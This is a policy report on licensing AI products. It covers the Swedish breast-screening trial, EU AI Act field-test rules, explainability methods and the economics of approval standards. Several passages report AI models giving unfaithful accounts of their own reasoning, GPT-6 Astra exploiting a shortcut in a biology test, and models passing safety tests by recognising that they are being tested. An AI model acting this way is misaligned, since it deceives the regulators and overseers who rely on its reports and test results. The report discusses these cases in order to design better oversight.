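Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, an AI system gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 9 or less, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and the areas the AI had marked as suspicious.

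The researchers then followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, meaning cancers diagnosed between one screening and the next. Interval cancers tend to be more dangerous than those found at screening, and some are tumours that the radiologists missed. Without this follow-up, a system could look good just by flagging more harmless lumps.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
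|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening thus caught a larger share of cancers in the AI group, with no more false alarms. Earlier results from the same trial showed that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. These results are strong because the two groups differed only by chance and in how the radiologists read the scans.

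Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% less common to 18% more common. The researchers had set out to show that AI-supported reading was at most 20% worse. The result narrowly met that standard but did not show that AI-supported reading was better. The precision of the comparison depends on the number of interval cancers, and there were only 175 among the 106,000 women.

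It is also uncertain how many of the extra cancers found at screening would ever have made the women ill, and whether earlier detection will save lives. The trial covered one country, one AI system and one make of scanner, and most of its radiologists were experienced. A licensing authority could reasonably approve this system for similar clinics, but it would need more evidence before approving a different system or letting the AI read scans alone.

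Nearly five years passed between the first scan and the full results. That delay is tolerable for a product that does one job and can stay the same for years, but a general-purpose model would be several generations out of date by then. Regulators of such models could still use randomised trials for questions that can be answered faster, for example by giving a random half of a company's programmers a new coding agent for a month and counting the faults that reach customers.

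### Who bears the risk of a test

In Utah the patients bear most of the medical risk, but they have agreed to it. Before the system discusses a renewal, Doctronic has to tell them that they are dealing with AI, how it will use their data and where they can complain. They can ask for a doctor at any point. If the AI harms them, they can sue the company, which has also promised to cover claims against the state offices involved. The woman whom the Cruise car dragged in San Francisco was not a customer and, like other pedestrians there, had not been given a choice about the risk.

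The EU's AI Act sets detailed rules to protect people in field tests. They apply when a provider tests a system the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring software, on real people before putting it on the market. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the provider must submit a test plan to the national authority and register the test. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. The test may last up to six months, and the provider can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why.

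Participants must give informed consent, and they can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask for their data to be deleted. Law enforcement tests are exempt from the consent requirement where asking for consent would defeat the test, but then the test must not harm the people in it. Qualified staff must oversee the system and be able to reverse or disregard its decisions. After a serious incident, the provider must fix the problem immediately or else suspend or end the test. Inspectors can arrive unannounced, and the provider is liable for any damage.

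The requirement that decisions be reversible is perhaps the most useful of these. An employer can reconsider a job applicant whom the software wrongly rejected, if someone notices in time. But the rule works less well for physical actions than for decisions on paper, because nobody can reverse a car crash, for example. The time limit also creates a problem. To complete 30,000 renewals in six months, a company would need to process about 165 a day, which is a large service for a test.

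Under the Act, a field test that meets these conditions does not count as putting the system on the market, and one that breaks them can lose that protection. The line between a test and a release is less clear elsewhere. Britain's Health Research Authority, or HRA (2026), asked the Commission for more clarity about when work with AI counts as research. Charging a fee doesn't settle whether a product has been released. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, but says the money covers identity checks and medical records. Whether the results can still stop the product matters more. If a company has no limit on its number of users, no end date and no result that would count as failure, it has released the product, even if it calls this a test.

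A regulator can use the rule of three to decide how fast a test should grow. After *n* uses without a harmful failure, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. If it then allows another *n* uses, it should expect fewer than three harmful failures in that stage. Each stage can therefore be as large as all the earlier ones together without raising this upper bound. Utah's second phase is four times the size of its first, which raises the bound to twelve, although doctors still review every decision afterwards in that phase. The review plan sets no maximum for the third phase. Three wrong renewals that a pharmacist or doctor can correct may be acceptable in order to learn how well the system works. If each failure could kill hundreds of people, three would be unacceptable, and the regulator would need convincing evidence from the safety assessment before it allowed any field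 test.

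## What can an explainability review establish?

A field test can show how often a product fails, but it often can't show why, and the regulator needs to know why to predict how the product will perform elsewhere. Suppose an AI system that looks for cancer in images of tissue does well in one hospital's trial. It will probably work in other hospitals if it has learned to recognise tumours, but it will do badly almost anywhere else if it has learned to recognise the pen marks that the trial hospital's pathologists leave near suspicious cells.

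An explainability review can catch a shortcut like this, but it is much weaker evidence that a system reasons well. An explanation can also be accurate without helping the person who reads it.

### Four meanings of "explainable"

People use the word "explainability" for at least four things. The table shows what each would look like at a bank that uses AI to decide on loans.

| What a reviewer might ask for | Example | Who uses it |
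|---|---|---|
| A model simple enough to read | A one-page table of points, with 30 points off for a missed payment | The regulator and the bank's staff, who can check every rule |
| An after-the-fact explanation of one output | "Your missed payment lowered your score by 30 points" | The loan officer and the applicant |
| An account of the model's internal workings | A map of the parts of a neural network that respond to postcodes | The developer and the regulator's specialists |
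| A justification of the decision | An argument that the bank may lawfully refuse people on these grounds | The applicant, the regulator and the courts |

A bank can explain a decision without justifying it. A complete account of how its software reached a refusal might show unlawful discrimination. EU data protection law lets people contest certain fully automated decisions, and the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt has argued that it requires a justification more than a description of how the software works. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) discuss her argument in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*. Malgieri and Pasquale also ask for a justification in their licensing scheme.

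A readable model is the easiest to review, and it isn't always less accurate. In *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025), Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues compared three ways to predict heart attacks from 22 facts about each of 10,000 synthetic patients. They measured how well each model separated high-risk from low-risk patients, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. A neural network scored 0.80. Logistic regression, whose weights fit on a page, scored 0.90, and a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, scored 0.96. A better-tuned network might have closed the gap, but an applicant who wants a licence for an unreadable model should at least have to show that a readable one does worse. This will be easy for images and language, where readable models rarely perform well.

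### How software explains a refused loan

SHAP, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, is one of the most common ways to explain a single output after the fact. It takes the difference between an applicant's score and a reference score, and divides it among the facts about the applicant. Here is an invented example with only two facts, in which the bank lends to anyone with at least 35 points:

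| Applicant | Score |
|---|---|
| A typical applicant | 60 |
| The same, but with Ms Lee's postcode | 50 |
| The same, but with Ms Lee's missed payment | 40 |
| Ms Lee, with both | 10 |

Ms Lee scores 50 points below the typical applicant. If we change the postcode before the missed payment, the postcode lowers her score by 10 points (from 60 to 50). If we change it afterwards, it lowers her score by 30 (from 40 to 10). SHAP averages over all possible orders, so it attributes 20 points to the postcode. The missed payment gets the average of 20 and 40, which is 30. The two contributions add up to the full 50-point gap. With dozens of facts there are far too many orders to try, so the software estimates the averages.

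If the bank would rather not mention postcodes, which can be a proxy for ethnicity, it can compare Ms Lee with a typical applicant from her own postcode, who has 50 points. The missed payment then accounts for the whole 40-point difference and the postcode for none of it. The arithmetic is correct, and neither the model nor the decision has changed.

The bank could also use a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have reversed the decision. Ms Lee would have got the loan if she hadn't missed the payment (50 points) or if she had a typical postcode (40 points). The bank can truthfully tell her about the missed payment and leave out the postcode.

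Using standard research data, Bordt and colleagues showed how much room real models leave for such choices. One dataset had 20 facts about each borrower, and with a common type of model, every borrower had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations. On diabetes data, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently depending on which model had made it. A lender could therefore choose between equally accurate models partly for the explanations they produce. Most worryingly, on breast cancer data, the explanations for a model with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those for the same model trained on random labels, which can't have taught it anything about cancer.

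Bordt and colleagues don't object to these methods in general. A developer looking for bugs wants the most revealing explanation and can learn a lot by trying several. But a bank that expects a complaint has an incentive to choose the explanation that is hardest to challenge, and because no explanation is uniquely correct, nobody can easily prove that it chose the wrong one. A company applying for a licence has much the same incentive.

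### Testing an explanation by changing the inputs

A regulator that can run the model can at least find out whether an explanation is false. Suppose the bank has submitted the explanation in which Ms Lee's postcode played no part. A reviewer could test it as follows:

1. Change only the postcode to a typical one and run the model again. Ms Lee's score rises from 10 to 40, so the postcode did matter.
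2. Restore the postcode and remove the missed payment. Her score rises to 50, which matches the 40 points in the explanation.
3. Repeat this for several hundred refused applicants, and also change facts picked at random. If the explanations are faithful, changing the facts they rank highest should move the scores much more than changing random ones.
4. Make trivial changes, such as €5 more income, and check that the explanations stay nearly the same.
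5. Scramble what the model has learned and produce the explanations again. If they look the same as before, they didn't depend on what the model had learned.

Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025) recommend these kinds of checks in *Before the Clinic*, a guide to preparing medical AI for clinical evaluation. In a licensing review, the regulator should also choose the explanation method and comparison group itself, because otherwise the bank could reply that it compared Ms Lee only with her neighbours.

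The altered inputs have to be realistic. If a reviewer changes a borrower's age from 60 to 20 but leaves in 35 years of employment, the model may react to the impossible combination. Images have the same problem. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of more than 100 studies, Innani, You and colleagues warn that blacking out part of a tissue image creates something unlike any real tissue. They suggest blurring the region or filling it in with neighbouring tissue.

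Bordt and colleagues would say that a reviewer who can do all this no longer needs the bank's explanations and should directly test whether the model treats groups of people differently. That is probably right for finding discrimination. But users will rely on the explanations a product shows them, so the regulator has the same reason to check those explanations as to check the label on a drug.

### Do explanations help the people who read them?

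In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether explanations keep clinicians from being misled by a bad model. They gave 457 clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows the change in percentage points when they saw a model's predictions.

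| | Predictions only | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations were images that highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind each prediction. For the biased models, the images showed the fault. In one example from the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they showed that a model was relying on low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice the fault and stop relying on the predictions.

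The explanations recovered about 2.3 of the lost points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 better. The explanations could therefore still be useful, but even a 7.2-point gain would leave the clinicians well below their accuracy without AI. The study was an online survey with fairly young participants, and clinicians might be more careful with real patients.

The same images might have been more useful to a regulator, who could put 200 of them side by side and notice that the highlighted areas keep falling on bone. A clinician is less likely to notice this pattern while seeing one patient at a time and trying to make a diagnosis.

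The UK study by Alattal and colleagues, which the MHRA convened and a government fund paid for, also looked at how clinicians use explanations. Eight clinicians each diagnosed ten of the synthetic patients, then saw the neural network's prediction, its confidence and an explanation. In five of six disagreements, clinicians moved to the AI's answer. This made them more accurate overall, but it also led to a wrong diagnosis of a high-risk patient. The regulators in the project saw this as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. The study is tiny, and because clinicians saw the explanation together with the prediction, it can't show whether the explanation persuaded them or just the prediction.

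In the project's workshops, the regulators mostly wanted to know which facts influenced the model across all patients, and had little interest in individual cases. Clinicians wanted explanations for individual patients, but found the charts produced by a method called LIME too slow to read in a busy clinic. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the results. Because the alterations are random, LIME can give a different explanation each time, so the team ran it 20 times per case. Another method produced counterfactuals, which are changes to a patient's details that would lower the predicted risk of a heart attack, but some of them required the patient to become younger.

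*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2026) describes a simpler solution found by a team in Norway. Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues spent 18 months following the development of a system that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. They observed the clinic for 73 hours while clinicians tried the system on nine infants. The developers had expected to need methods like SHAP and LIME. But when the system gave one infant a risk of 1% and the clinicians were slightly worried, a specialist asked to see what the model had detected in the video.

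The developers then added a graph of the predicted risk for each five-second stretch, so that clinicians could replay the suspicious parts. "Now I can compare what I see with what the model sees," the specialist said. When the system later put another infant's risk at 76%, the clinicians disagreed, but they watched the video again, did a further assessment and decided to monitor the child more closely.

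The graph helps the clinicians because they are experts and still have the video, but it doesn't show how the model works. Sporsem and colleagues studied only three clinicians at one hospital, and they measured trust, not whether the diagnoses improved. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* is also limited to a yes-or-no judgment about chest X-rays, which readers could inspect again. The result may not carry over to evidence that people can't easily revisit, and a rejected borrower has nothing comparable to a video or an X-ray to go back to.

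A regulator could test directly whether users trust a product's explanations blindly. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers secretly gave clinicians shuffled, meaningless explanations in ten cases to see how their dosing decisions and confidence changed. If users are as confident with shuffled explanations as with real ones, the real explanations are not working as a safeguard.

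### Can a language model explain itself?

A language model can give reasons for an answer in ordinary English, but it produces those reasons the same way it produces any other text, and they may not describe what led to the answer.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably caused the switch, so a faithful account of its reasoning would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Developers have since replaced both models, and newer ones may do better or worse. The test is cheap to run, so a regulator could repeat it for every application.

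Written reasoning is better at revealing a fault than at ruling one out. Transcripts exposed the shortcut that early versions of GPT-6 Astra had found in a biology test. If the shortcut hadn't appeared in them, OpenAI's staff still couldn't have concluded that the models had solved the problem honestly.

Innani and colleagues point out that models that put images into words mainly describe what is in an image, not which features led to a particular prediction. A model might correctly mention fused glands in a tissue sample even though its prediction depended on the colour of the stain.

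Written reasoning might help users even when it isn't faithful, or mislead them even when it is, so the regulator needs to test its effect on users separately. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* has a suitable design. The study randomly assigned 101 physicians to diagnose radiology cases with no AI advice, a standard answer, a list of possible diagnoses or step-by-step reasoning. A regulator could ask for the same comparison with some wrong answers included, since that is when users most need the reasoning to help.

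Interpretability researchers try to avoid the problem by studying the network itself. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described carrying the one. They could see from the pathways that this was false, which no one could have known from the written answer alone. But their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

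Interpretability research explains too little of a model's internal workings for a regulator to require a full account of them. Researchers can still use it to choose experiments. If they find a part of the network that seems to respond to signs of a test, they can suppress it and check whether the model behaves worse. If it doesn't, its good behaviour in the safety assessment is stronger evidence of safety. These tools have had less influence outside language models. In their 2026 review, Innani and colleagues still describe sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into features that people may be able to interpret, as promising but without meaningful uptake in pathology.

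### The European aviation rules

European aviation may be the field closest to making explainability part of product approval. Conventional aviation software standards assume that engineers start from written requirements. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that these standards aren't enough for AI, because a neural network learns its behaviour from data instead.

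In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened a three-month consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, whose main elements include explainability, technical robustness and the mitigation of safety risks. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the requirements depend on how much authority the system has and how much it could affect safety. EASA left the link to existing aviation rules for a second proposal, so the first doesn't by itself settle what an aircraft maker has to show.

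An earlier EASA concept paper treats explainability as a matter of who needs the information and when. If an AI system helps a pilot find the runway, the pilot needs to know within seconds that glare has made its output uncertain, and a chart of influential pixels would be useless. An accident investigator has months and wants recordings detailed enough to reconstruct what happened. The system therefore needs two kinds of explanation, and an applicant could succeed at one and fail at the other.

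The concept paper also covers systems that nobody can explain well enough. The applicant may then have to reduce the risk in other ways, for example with a monitor that checks the AI's output and a conventional backup that can take over. The applicant can't rely only on the pilot to catch mistakes. In a paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, which is consistent with the results from the clinicians in Jabbour's study.

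### Should an unexplained product fail?

Innani and colleagues recommend that companies present explanations to regulators as supporting evidence, not as a substitute for clinical validation, robustness tests or monitoring after release. They also report that a panel of 37 experts convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology considered performance and generalisability essential for AI-based biomarkers, and recommended explainability without making it mandatory.

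A pass-or-fail review would also lack a clear standard because, according to Innani and colleagues, neither the FDA nor the European system for medical devices specifies how much evidence of explainability is enough. They propose that simple visual explanations might be enough for low-risk products, while moderate-risk products should also pass numerical tests of faithfulness, and high-risk products should need several methods and tests at several hospitals. This is a sensible start, though two methods can agree because they share a weakness.

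An accurate system that nobody can explain is the hardest case for licensing. Suppose such a system misses 20 of every 1,000 cancers and the best explainable one misses 50 (both figures are made up). A regulator that refused the more accurate system would leave 30 more cancers undetected in every 1,000. Medicine has long accepted treatments based on their results. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. The Swedish breast-screening trial counted cancers, so its result doesn't depend on anyone knowing why the AI gave a scan a score of 10.

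But the rate of 20 missed cancers per 1,000 comes from the hospitals in the trial. Without a good explanation, the regulator has less reason to expect the same result with a different scanner or different patients. It could still license the system by requiring trials at more hospitals, which would cost more, or by limiting the licence to places like those in the trial.

The case for requiring an explainability review before approval is stronger when mistakes stay hidden. A missed cancer usually comes to light, so a trial can count it, but if a bank wrongly refuses an applicant a loan, nobody finds out that she would have repaid it. Good trial results are therefore weaker evidence for lending or hiring software than for a cancer detector. People rejected by such software also need reasons that they can challenge. Bordt and colleagues argue that a society that is unwilling to give the company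 any discretion has to forbid unreadable models for that use. For loans, this may reduce accuracy only slightly, because readable models often do well with tabular data.

Requiring an explanation for every product could also backfire, because companies would have a reason to submit whichever explanation sounded best, and SHAP and LIME can produce many different ones. A better rule would let some products go without explanations but fail any explanation that doesn't match the model's behaviour. The prescription-renewal system could then get a licence even if nobody fully understood the general-purpose model inside it, as long as testing supported the reasons it gave patients for refusing a renewal.

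## How strict should the standard for approval be?

A regulator that raises its standard will usually license fewer unsafe products and refuse more safe ones. How strict the standard should be depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and on which companies apply. Companies decide whether to apply partly based on the standard.

### Licensing an unsafe product or refusing a safe one

Suppose 100 companies apply for a licence and 20 of their products are unsafe. The review catches 90% of the unsafe products and wrongly refuses 10% of the safe ones.

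| | Licensed | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| 20 unsafe products | 2 | 18 |
| 80 safe products | 72 | 8 |

A stricter review might catch 95% of the unsafe products but refuse 25% of the safe ones (all these figures are made up). It would license one unsafe product instead of two, and refuse 20 safe products instead of eight. The public would lose 12 more safe products to avoid one more unsafe one, which is worthwhile only if an unsafe product does more than 12 times as much harm as a safe one does good.

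How strict the review should be depends heavily on whether a harmful product can be withdrawn. Suppose a safe product is worth $10 million a month to the public for two years, until something better replaces it, so wrongly refusing it costs $240 million. Suppose an unsafe product does $60 million of damage a month. If the regulator withdraws it after six months, the damage is $360 million, only one and a half times the cost of a wrongful refusal, and the lenient review is better. If the product is an open-weight model that nobody can recall, and it does damage for ten years, the total is $7.2 billion, or 30 times the cost of a wrongful refusal, and the strict review is better.

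Refusing or delaying approval does more harm when the product saves lives. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, AI-supported reading found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than two radiologists did. In a country that screens a million women a year, a year's delay would leave about 1,400 cancers undetected until later, although some might never have made the women ill. Nobody knew the size of this benefit until the trial measured it.

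Approving harmful drugs and delaying useful ones have both probably killed many people, but the estimates are rough. Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, give an example of each. An FDA epidemiologist linked the painkiller Vioxx, which the agency had approved, to between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths from 1999 to 2003. The physician William Wardell estimated that the late arrival of one beta-blocker, a type of heart drug, caused over 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting find this plausible but note that Wardell used no rigorous statistical method, and they knew of nobody who had confirmed the figure.

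Officials get blamed much more for approving a harmful product than for delaying a good one. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* calls the people who die waiting for a drug to be approved an "invisible graveyard." *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) models a regulator whose critics will know how its decisions turned out. In the model, the regulator limits or delays approval even when it isn't waiting for new information. A law could counter this by requiring the regulator to publish an estimate of what the public loses from each refusal and delay.

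### How the standard changes who applies

The example assumed that 20 of the 100 products were unsafe. Carpenter and Ting argue that the share of unsafe products depends on what companies expect the regulator to do. If the regulator often approves unsafe products, more companies will submit them.

Suppose testing a product costs *c*, a licence is worth *v*, and a worthless product passes with probability *a*. A company that knows its product is worthless will still gain from applying, on average, if

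*a* × *v* > *c*.

If testing costs $10 million and a licence is worth $500 million, the regulator deters companies with worthless products only if *a*, the chance that such a product is approved, is below 10/500, or 2%. At 5%, these companies would make an average profit of $15 million per application after paying for testing.

Tetenov (2016, *An economic theory of statistical testing*) showed that a regulator can deter every company that knows its product is bad by committing to a test that a bad product passes with probability *c*/*v*, where *c* is the company's cost of testing and *v* is its gain from approval. He estimated this ratio at around 15% for an average phase 3 drug trial. A drug trial normally gives a useless drug about a 2.5% chance of success, so deterrence alone would not justify such a strict test for the average drug.

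But some drugs are worth far more than average. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, calculated what a company could expect to earn by putting a placebo through $50 million of trials under three simplified versions of the FDA's standard:

| Evidence required | Chance that a placebo passes | If approval is worth $1 billion | If it is worth $10 billion | If it is worth $100 billion |
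|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
| One trial with a stronger result | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million |
| One success in two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

Requiring two successful trials therefore deters bluffing for almost every drug, while requiring one success in two trials barely deters it for an ordinary drug. The FDA has since made one trial plus confirming evidence its default. If it accepted only one trial at the usual 2.5% threshold, bluffing would be profitable for any drug worth more than $2 billion, so deterring it for those drugs depends on the confirming evidence.

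Bluffing matters because it makes approval weaker evidence that a product works. In another of Bates and colleagues' examples, a trial costs $10 million, approval is worth $1 billion, and there are 20 useless drugs for every effective one. The test passes 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones. Since all the companies apply, 56% of the approved drugs are useless. If approval were worth only $100 million, every drug approved under the same test would work, because companies with useless drugs would not apply.

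A very strict standard also drives away companies with good products. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, modelled a company that pays for research and a regulator that decides when it has seen enough. The regulator doesn't pay for the research, so it tends to ask for more. The company anticipates this and gives up sooner after poor early results, even on some good products. The regulator does better if it commits in advance to a somewhat more lenient standard, because it then gets more evidence. This is a good reason to publish pass marks before testing starts and not raise them during testing.

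Their model also partly supports critics of licensing. When research or delay is costly enough, society can be better off if the company decides when to stop testing and the evaluator can only accept or reject the product on the evidence available at that point.

### Why the calculation is harder for AI

Carpenter and Ezell point out that these models assume the regulator can see every test and knows what it costs. But an AI developer can test privately as often as it likes. If a bad product has a 5% chance of passing each time, and the developer makes 20 independent attempts and submits the best, the chance of a pass is 64%. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, find that the less it costs to run additional tests, the stronger the results a regulator should demand from each one. Many AI tests cost little to repeat, since most of the expense is in building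 them. The regulator could also run the deciding test itself, on tasks the developer hasn't seen.

Cheap tests weaken deterrence too. If testing costs $1 million and the licence is worth $5 billion, submitting a bad product is unprofitable only if its chance of passing is below 0.02%. No one can currently show that an AI safety test is that reliable. In a drug trial, random assignment lets statisticians calculate how often a useless drug will succeed by luck. A hazardous AI model can pass because the test missed the hazard or because the model recognised that it was being tested, and neither has a known probability. GPT-6 Astra, for example, had a clean record in OpenAI's test but not in the UK AI Security Institute's version.

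A second test helps less with AI models than with drugs. Requiring two drug trials instead of one reduces a placebo's chance of passing from 2.5% to 0.0625%, because luck in one trial doesn't carry over to the next. But if a model passes two similar tests by recognising that it is being tested, the second adds almost no evidence. An AI regulator would gain more from a different kind of test than from repeating the same one with a stricter pass mark.

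Deterrence also works only on companies that know their product is bad. Bates and colleagues assume that companies know whether their product is bad, while Carpenter and Ting assume only that the company knows more than the regulator. The developer of a dangerous model may sincerely believe it is safe. It would then apply no matter how small the chance that a dangerous model is approved, so the regulator would have to find the danger itself.

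Finally, Henry and Ottaviani assume that a refused product does neither good nor harm. But a developer can still use a refused model internally, and someone can still steal it. So a strict standard for releasing frontier models prevents less harm than these calculations suggest, unless the law also covers what happens before release.

### What happened with drugs and medical devices

Economists have argued about the drawbacks of drug approval since 1973, when Sam Peltzman compared the number of new drugs before and after a 1962 American law required proof that a drug works. The number had fallen by more than half, and he concluded that patients had lost more by missing out on new drugs than they had gained by avoiding ineffective ones. Critics replied that the fall began before 1962, that the number also fell in Britain, where the American law didn't apply, and that counting drugs doesn't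 distinguish major advances from minor variants. The fall was steeper in America than in Britain, so the law probably explains some of it, but a before-and-after comparison can't show how much.

*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) has a better comparison because it follows the same products under two regulatory regimes. It covers coronary stents, the small tubes that hold open narrowed heart arteries, from 2004 to 2013. European rules required evidence that a stent was safe. The FDA also required evidence that it worked, which often meant a large randomised trial.

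| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Stents a doctor could choose from, on average | 39 | 11 |
| Share with a published trial | 20% of those sold only in the EU | 85% |
| Average patients in a published trial | 280 for those sold only in the EU | 1,313 |

Stents sold in both markets also reached European doctors ten months before American doctors. To find out whether the extra American evidence was worth the wait, Grennan and Town studied European hospitals' use of stents that were undergoing American trials. Use of these stents became steadier over time and increased on average, as one would expect if doctors were learning from the trials and valued what they learned. Use of stents without such trials showed neither pattern.

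Grennan and Town fitted a model to these data and estimated that Europe would gain most overall from trials at least 16 to 17 months longer than it required, and that requiring more testing could raise the total benefit from stents there by 3 to 7%. They couldn't distinguish American policy from the best policy in their model. This is the best evidence that a demanding standard can do more good than harm. But both regimes already tested for safety, so the study doesn't measure the value of safety testing. Heart specialists also follow trial results closely, while an employer buying hiring software may not read any.

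In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) studied what happened when the FDA relaxed its rules for established devices. The agency moved 12 device types from its strictest class to the middle one, and 56 from the middle class to the least strict. Rogers compared these devices before and after each move with similar devices whose class hadn't changed.

When devices left the strictest class, patents and applications to the FDA rose by 140% or more. The number of firms applying to the FDA for the first time rose by 600%, though from a base of one firm per device type every ten years. Serious injuries and deaths did not change consistently, but Rogers' preferred comparison suggests that hospitalisations may have increased.

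When devices moved to the lightest class, innovation increased less. The prices of outpatient procedures that used them fell by 32%, and hospitalisations linked to them fell by 61 to 71%. Rogers argues that the devices became safer because companies could no longer use the FDA's clearance as a defence when an injured patient sued. Large companies, which have more to lose in court, improved safety the most. When the FDA relaxed its rules for another group of devices in 2015, their makers had already lost this defence, and safety didn't improve.

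Age mattered too, as relaxing the rules tended to make older types of device safer and newer ones more dangerous. The effect switched from harm to benefit at about 30 years on the market for devices leaving the strictest class, and 63 years for those moving to the lightest. These ages come from a straight line fitted to scattered results, so they are too imprecise to write into law. But the pattern makes sense, since engineers understand how an old type of device fails. It supports starting with a strict standard for a new kind of AI product and relaxing it once its failures are well known, provided that injured people can still sue.

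Ariel Stern found in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) that the first device of its kind spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in FDA review than later ones. She estimated that such a delay costs at least 7% of the total expense of bringing a high-risk device to market. The delay had little to do with how novel the technology was, and Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* attributes it to regulatory uncertainty. An AI regulator would see many products with no precedent, so it could save a lot of time by publishing its requirements for each type early.

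### Provisional licences and unfinished studies

A provisional licence, like the one Britain is considering for medical AI, gives a regulator an option between a full licence and a refusal when the evidence is promising but thin. Its limits also discourage bluffing by making the licence less valuable. In Bates and colleagues' scheme, the regulator caps a company's profit according to the strength of its evidence. If testing costs $10 million and 8% of worthless products would pass an early test, a company that bluffs loses money on average when the licence is worth less than $125 million. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends this approach to trials that change as results come in, with the regulator deciding how widely a company may market the product. For AI, a cap on the number of users would be easier to enforce than a cap on profit, and it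 would also limit the harm if the product proved unsafe.

The FDA's accelerated approval shows what can happen without a cap. The agency may approve a drug on weaker or indirect evidence and wait for better data, while the company sells as much as it can. The FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab this way after one trial had succeeded and another had failed. Under such a lenient standard, a placebo worth $10 billion if approved has an expected profit of $444 million (third row of the table above).

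Companies also have little reason to finish their studies once they are selling the product, because the results might end those sales. Five years after the 2008 approvals, companies had fulfilled 26 of the 85 studies they had promised and the FDA was reviewing another eight, so 60% were still outstanding. Some of those studies may have taken longer for good reasons.

The simplest remedy is a provisional licence that expires on a fixed date unless the company has delivered the results. The company then loses money by delaying, and the regulator doesn't have to start a case against it. The regulator could also require the study to begin before sales do. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to do this for accelerated approvals. A third option is a deposit that the company gets back when it reports the results, whatever they are.

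An expiry date works only if the regulator is willing to enforce it. After two years, millions of people might depend on the product, and officials would be tempted to extend the licence. A cap on the number of users reduces that temptation. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, analyse activities that are costly to undo and whose harm becomes clear only after they start. They find that in some of these cases the regulator should promise not to reconsider its decision. A provisional licence is a poor choice in those cases, and it would be almost meaningless for an open-weight model because nobody can take back the copies.

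The product also has to generate useful evidence while it is on sale. Grennan and Town found that European doctors learned practically nothing from ordinary use of stents, because no one systematically recorded which stent each patient had and what happened afterwards. If learning after release could match a clinical trial at no extra cost, the total benefit from stents would rise by an estimated 15 to 18%. AI companies can record use much more easily than stent makers, but they often don't know what later happens to users. The licence should therefore specify which outcomes the company has to track.

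The research gives some support to easier approval followed by firmer control. Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, compare approval, withdrawal and liability, and conclude that approval should be lenient wherever regulators use it. *Breakthrough or Breakaway Innovation* (2026) proposes that the FDA supervise devices in its fast-track programme more closely, and that their makers have less protection from lawsuits. Both approaches assume that somebody can stop the harm or pay for it, which may not be true of the worst harms from frontier models.

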